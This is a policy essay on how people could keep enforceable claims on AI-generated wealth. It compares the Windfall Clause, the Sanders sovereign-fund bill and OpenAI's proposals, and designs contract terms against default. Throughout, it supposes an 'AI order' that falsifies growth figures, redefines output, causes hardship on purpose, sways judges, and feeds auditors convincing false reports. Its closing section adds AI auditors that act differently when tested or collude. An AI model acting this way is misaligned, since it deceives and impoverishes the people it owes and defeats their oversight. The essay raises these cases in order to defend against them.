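In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. It would owe 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion.

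More recent proposals rely on public funds. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would make companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue give half their shares to a federal fund. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels notes that OpenAI left open how to seed the fund, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere proposed that large companies pay an annual levy of 2.5% of their market value in shares.

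| Proposal | What payment depends on | Who measures it | What excuses nonpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A firm's profits relative to world output | Not specified | Low profits, and possibly high taxes |
| Sanders bill | Market value of the fund's shares | Stock markets, or the Treasury for unlisted shares | No excuse needed, since Congress can appropriate less |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Returns on the fund's investments | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
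| Altman's levy | Each company's market value | Stock markets, for listed companies | A value below the cutoff |

The gaps in OpenAI's plan are unsurprising, since OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory."

The Windfall Clause might also excuse a firm whose combined tax and clause payments exceeded "some reasonable threshold." A firm with influence over its government could exploit this by accepting a heavy tax that the government returned as subsidies, then claiming relief from its pledge.

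The Sanders bill authorizes yearly payments of 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs. But Congress would have to appropriate the money, and Alaska's governor was able to halve that state's dividend because it needed an annual appropriation. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the first payment could exceed $1,000 per person. It also argues that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses if they lost value. The fund would own half their shares, however, so if the shares lost half their value, the payment would fall to about $500.

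The fund could also run short of cash, because the bill says that no payment shall require it to sell its shares. To make its payments without selling any, it would need dividends of about 5% of the shares' value, far more than most technology companies pay. A cash shortage would not excuse a company from Altman's levy, because the company can issue new shares even when it has no cash. A fund that kept every share from the levy would own about 22% of each company after ten years. But people could not spend anything until the companies paid dividends or the fund sold shares.

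None of this is law. The Congressional Research Service, in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), says companies or shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. It also says that President Trump had reportedly discussed government stakes in AI firms, but that no details were public as of July. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* says one idea from those talks was to put AI shares into "Trump Accounts."

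A claim on a windfall can pay less than expected even when nobody cheats. The United States taxed windfall oil profits in the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* puts the gross revenue at $80 billion, against a projected $393 billion. People who depended on such a claim would need a way to tell a real shortfall from an invented one.

### What a false growth figure is worth

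Suppose an AI order produces 1,000 and people hold a claim to 2% of that output, or 20. If growth falls below 3%, the claim pays only 0.5%, or 5. In a year of exactly 3% growth, the AI order can save 15 by reporting 2.9%. If the claim were 2% of output every year, the same false report would lower measured output by about 1 and save only 0.02.

A sliding scale is a compromise. The claim could pay 2% of output when growth is 3% or more, falling steadily to 0.5% when growth is −2%. The last column in the table shows the penalty needed to deter the AI order from lying if it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught.

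| Type of claim | Payment at 3% growth | Payment if it reports 2.9% | Saving | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 20 | 5 | 15 | 150 |
| Sliding scale | 20 | 19.68 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Flat share | 20 | 19.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The penalty for the threshold claim is more than seven times the annual payment, and people might have no way to impose it. They could probably impose the penalty for the flat share by adding it to the next payment.

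The flat share gives less relief than the sliding scale in a real disaster. If output fell from 1,000 to 900, an AI order would owe 18 under the flat share but 4.5 under the sliding scale. Under severe pressure, it might honor the smaller claim and repudiate the larger one. A reasonable compromise would be a flat share in ordinary years, with extra relief only after a short list of emergencies that outsiders can verify, such as a war or the loss of much of the power grid.

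Under a flat share, the AI order could also pay less by changing what counts as output. National accounts count goods and services for final use and leave out inputs used up in making them. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 is computing that AI systems use to run and improve one another. If the AI order reclassifies that computing as an input, output falls to 700 and the payment falls from 20 to 14. That saves 300 times as much as the false growth report, and the AI order could defend the change as ordinary accounting.

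No one has tested contract terms in an AI economy, so the defenses below are inferences from sovereign debt and court rulings on public promises.

### Redefining the index

A claim needs a fixed index with an agreed rule for revisions, because an index that nobody may revise will eventually stop describing the economy. Argentina's change of base year shows what can happen when the debtor controls the timing and the contract is unclear. Revisions can also change what a firm owes under the Windfall Clause, though less obviously, because the clause's brackets depend on world output. If statisticians revised world output up by 10% in the earlier example, the firm would owe about $437 billion instead of $488 billion, though its profits hadn't changed.

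One possible rule is to calculate the old and new indexes side by side for a year and adjust the share so that the payment stays the same:

new share = old share × (output on the old definition ÷ output on the new definition)

If a revision cut measured output from 1,000 to 800, the share would rise from 2% to 2.5%, and people would still receive 20. But this protects only the current payment. Suppose the excluded 200 grows by 20% a year and the remaining 800 by 5%. After ten years, the original claim would pay about 51 and the adjusted one about 33. An AI order that knew which activities would grow fastest could exclude them without changing today's payment and still reduce the payment in ten years by more than a third.

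For this reason, the agreement should also state what the index is meant to cover, and should require the claimants' consent to remove an activity from it. The Sanders bill is a partial precedent. It covers AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and the Treasury must adjust that threshold every year to keep it equivalent to the original as training methods improve. The purpose of each revision is clear, but the Treasury still decides what counts as equivalent.

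### Moving output outside it

A debtor can reduce what it owes by reorganizing its business, without changing the definition. The $5 trillion firm in the Windfall Clause example would owe $488 billion. If it split into two firms earning $2.5 trillion each, both would stay below the 20% bracket and together owe about $45 billion. Signatories could also lose business to firms that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about contractual loopholes and strategic accounting, and say that careful drafting could remove only part of the problem.

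The Sanders bill anticipates several such moves:

- It adds together the revenue of related companies when deciding whether they are large enough to be covered.
- If a company issues more shares, it must give the fund enough new ones to match them, so it can't dilute the public's half.
- It continues to cover many companies that move abroad while keeping most of their old owners or their American management, though it exempts those with substantial business in their new home country.
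- It makes companies split off their AI operations, so that the public's shares are in the AI business alone.

The required split would also let an AI company shift profits to the business it used to be part of, in which the public has no stake, by selling it services cheaply.

Private ownership makes such transfers harder to detect. Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, mainly because outsiders find it hard to value companies whose worth lies in their technology. The Sanders bill would have the Treasury value unlisted shares from recent sales, appraisals or other reasonable methods, which would leave the valuations open to dispute.

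Measuring output in several independent ways would make it harder to hide. The Sanders bill requires large buyers of AI services and equipment to report their purchases to the tax authorities and name the seller. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the reporting threshold at $25 million. A seller that understated its revenue would then have to explain why its customers reported more. In an AI economy, electricity use, chip production and freight could serve as additional physical measures.

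Under Sri Lanka's two-part test, payments rise or fall only if both measures support the change. A human claim could instead reduce payments only if every measure shows hardship, and restore them as soon as one shows recovery. An honest AI order would then sometimes get relief too late, or lose it too early, because one measure was wrong.

The measures used to verify hardship need to be independent of one another. If the AI order has a 20% chance of falsifying any one measure undetected, it has only a 0.8% chance of falsifying three independent ones. If the same AI system produces all three, the chance could still be 20%.

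### Causing the hardship

A debtor doesn't have to lie about hardship if it can profit from creating it. Under the threshold claim, an AI order could idle a few factories to reduce growth from 3% to 2.9%, losing about 1 in output but saving 15 in payments. Better statistics wouldn't help, because growth would really have slowed.

A claim should therefore pass a simple test:

fall in payment < cost to the debtor of causing the fall

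The sliding scale and the flat share both pass this test, because the same loss of 1 saves the AI order only 0.32 and 0.02, respectively. The Windfall Clause also passes, because O'Keefe and colleagues require that a firm always gain by earning more, and the firm keeps half of each extra dollar even in the top bracket.

Emergency clauses can fail the test even if the ordinary payment rule passes. Suppose relief begins when electricity supply drops by 10% for a month. The AI order could schedule all its maintenance for that month, lose little and collect the relief. With a longer measuring period, it would lose more by doing this, but the contract should also exclude self-inflicted harm. If a solar storm destroyed 60 units of output and the AI order idled another 40, relief should cover only the 60. The AI order should have to show how much damage the storm did.

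Neglect is harder to separate from bad luck. The storm may have done so much damage because the AI order never protected its transformers. As in the loan example, a judge could reduce the relief instead of refusing it. A list of required precautions, agreed in advance and inspected in calm years, would give the judge a firmer basis for the decision than hindsight.

The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue insolvent firms. Without such a rule, a company could become insolvent through its own decisions and then ask its claimants to pay for its rescue.

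### Influencing the judge

The loan example showed that an imperfect auditor can be valuable, as long as the debtor doesn't control the verdict. An AI order could control it by choosing the judges, paying them or deciding what they see.

The Sanders bill includes rules to keep the seven commissioners who would run its fund independent. They couldn't own shares in covered AI companies or have worked for one in the previous two years, and they couldn't take a job with one for five years after leaving office. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The fund would pay the commission's costs, so the companies couldn't directly threaten the commission's budget.

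These rules are meant to limit companies' influence, but the government would still have a role. The president would nominate commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and Congress would decide how much of the money to pay out. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who argues that the federal government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. A government that judged these companies' pleas of hardship would have the same conflict of interest, because it might prefer a high share price to a high payment.

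For human claims, the panel that hears a plea of hardship could include one member chosen by the claimants and one by AI owners. A lottery could choose the rest from a list both sides had approved before any dispute arose. The AI order then could not appoint a majority.

The panel also needs evidence that the AI order doesn't supply. It could run its own electricity meters, hire its own analysts and inspect sites without notice. If the AI order refused access, the panel would reject the plea. It would also help to set a deadline for the ruling and require full payment to continue unless the panel approved relief. A debtor that can withhold money while judges deliberate gains from delay, and Argentina's cases took years.

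### Making temporary cuts permanent

Alaska's dividend has varied widely since it was cut in 2016. According to the findings in the Sanders bill, residents received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. A person who relied on the dividend could hardly tell which amount was normal.

Cuts to a human claim should therefore expire automatically, and the AI order should have to prove its case again to renew one and later repay what it withheld. Suppose a claim of 20 a year drops to 10 for two years. At 5% interest, the AI order owes 20.5 in missed payments at the end of the second year. Repaying all of it a year later, along with the normal payment, would take about 41.5, which could cause another plea of hardship. Spread over five years, the catch-up payments would add about 4.7 a year.

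Catch-up payments also discourage false pleas if the interest rate is high enough, because the debtor gains only time. If AI systems could earn 30% a year on new investments, delaying a payment of 10 for a year at 5% interest would earn them a profit of 2.5. The rate should follow the return on investment in the AI economy, perhaps with a lower rate during verified disasters.

A catch-up rule restores only the missed payments and interest, so it is gentler than loss reinstatement, which can raise a country's debt far above the amount it missed. Catching up could still become unaffordable after a long disaster, so the panel might need the power to extend the schedule, but not to cancel what the AI order owes.

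### A subsistence floor

Catch-up payments do not help someone who starves before they arrive. Part of each human claim should therefore be a subsistence floor, an amount that covers basic needs and that no plea of hardship can reduce. The AI order would pay this floor before investing or paying other owners.

The floor should be food, housing, energy and medical care, or enough money to buy them at current prices. A fixed sum could become worthless if AIs outbid people for land and energy. The Sanders bill names a decent standard of living as one purpose of its fund, but it sets no minimum payment. OpenAI suggests cash, training and wage insurance that would expand when disruption from AI passes defined thresholds. Such thresholds tie support to people's needs, but an AI order that controlled the figures could understate the disruption.

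A floor matters most when output collapses. If output fell from 1,000 to 100, a flat 2% share would pay only 2, while a floor of 5 would give people 5% of what remained. An AI order might refuse to pay that much in an emergency, whatever it had promised. Using the earlier emergency numbers, an AI owner would honor a payment of at most 1.5 (6 ÷ 4), or 30% of its normal obligation of 5. If people needed more than that to survive, self-interest wouldn't lead the AI owner to pay the floor.

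Strong legal wording wouldn't close this gap by itself, just as it didn't fill the pension funds in Illinois.

### Assets outside the debtor's control

If payments fell below the floor, people could cover the shortfall from assets that the AI order doesn't hold. The bank guarantee in the Argentine warrant case had this advantage, since it paid out without Argentina's cooperation.

Suppose the floor is 5 a year and people want to survive a four-year emergency without any payments. They would need a reserve of 20, which is what the claim normally pays in a year. They could build it in ten years by setting aside 2 from each year's payment. The reserve should hold things people could use directly, such as food stocks, medicines, farmland and small power plants, because a bank balance would be of little use if AI systems ran the banks and refused to honor it.

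Shares in AI companies are less suitable for this purpose. They let people benefit from growth, and the public's votes might give early warning of trouble. But they would probably lose value in the same emergency that made the AI order stop paying, and the AI systems that ran the companies could withhold dividends. A sensible arrangement would use the reserve to keep people alive and shares to give them part of the growth.

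A reserve is also easier to build while people still have bargaining power. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that once the economy and the military no longer depend on ordinary people, elites will have no incentive to support a basic income. The pledge also looks cheap early on. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, the expected cost of its pledge would have been less than $1 billion in 2019. If the windfall arrived, the firm would owe $488 billion a year and have a much stronger reason to look for an excuse. Assets already transferred to the reserve wouldn't depend on the firm's willingness to pay.

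An asset is outside the debtor's control only if people can keep and use it. AI systems that ran the police, the power grid and the machinery on human-owned farms could cut people off from property they still legally owned. The reserve would have to run on equipment that people could operate and repair themselves, which would probably make it less efficient.

### When AI systems produce the figures

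All these terms work only if people can learn what is happening in the economy. That may be difficult if AI systems keep the accounts, design the machines and understand both better than any human auditor.

A panel that relied on AI-written reports could receive claims that were wrong but very convincing. It might not find the error until long after granting relief.

Auditors could use their own AI systems, preferably built by different developers from different data. To decide whether a system was worth using, people could first plant known errors in sample accounts and count how many it found. They could also include genuine cases of hardship and count how many it wrongly rejected. A system that recognized the tests might behave differently in a real case, and systems from different developers might share blind spots or collude.

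The safest terms are those that need the least interpretation. People can see whether food arrives, whether their homes have power and whether a payment is late, but they can't easily check whether a reported 4% fall in the output of AI-designed goods is real. This favors a floor that people can count for themselves and a flat share with few exceptions, even though both would sometimes deny relief to an AI order whose hardship was real.
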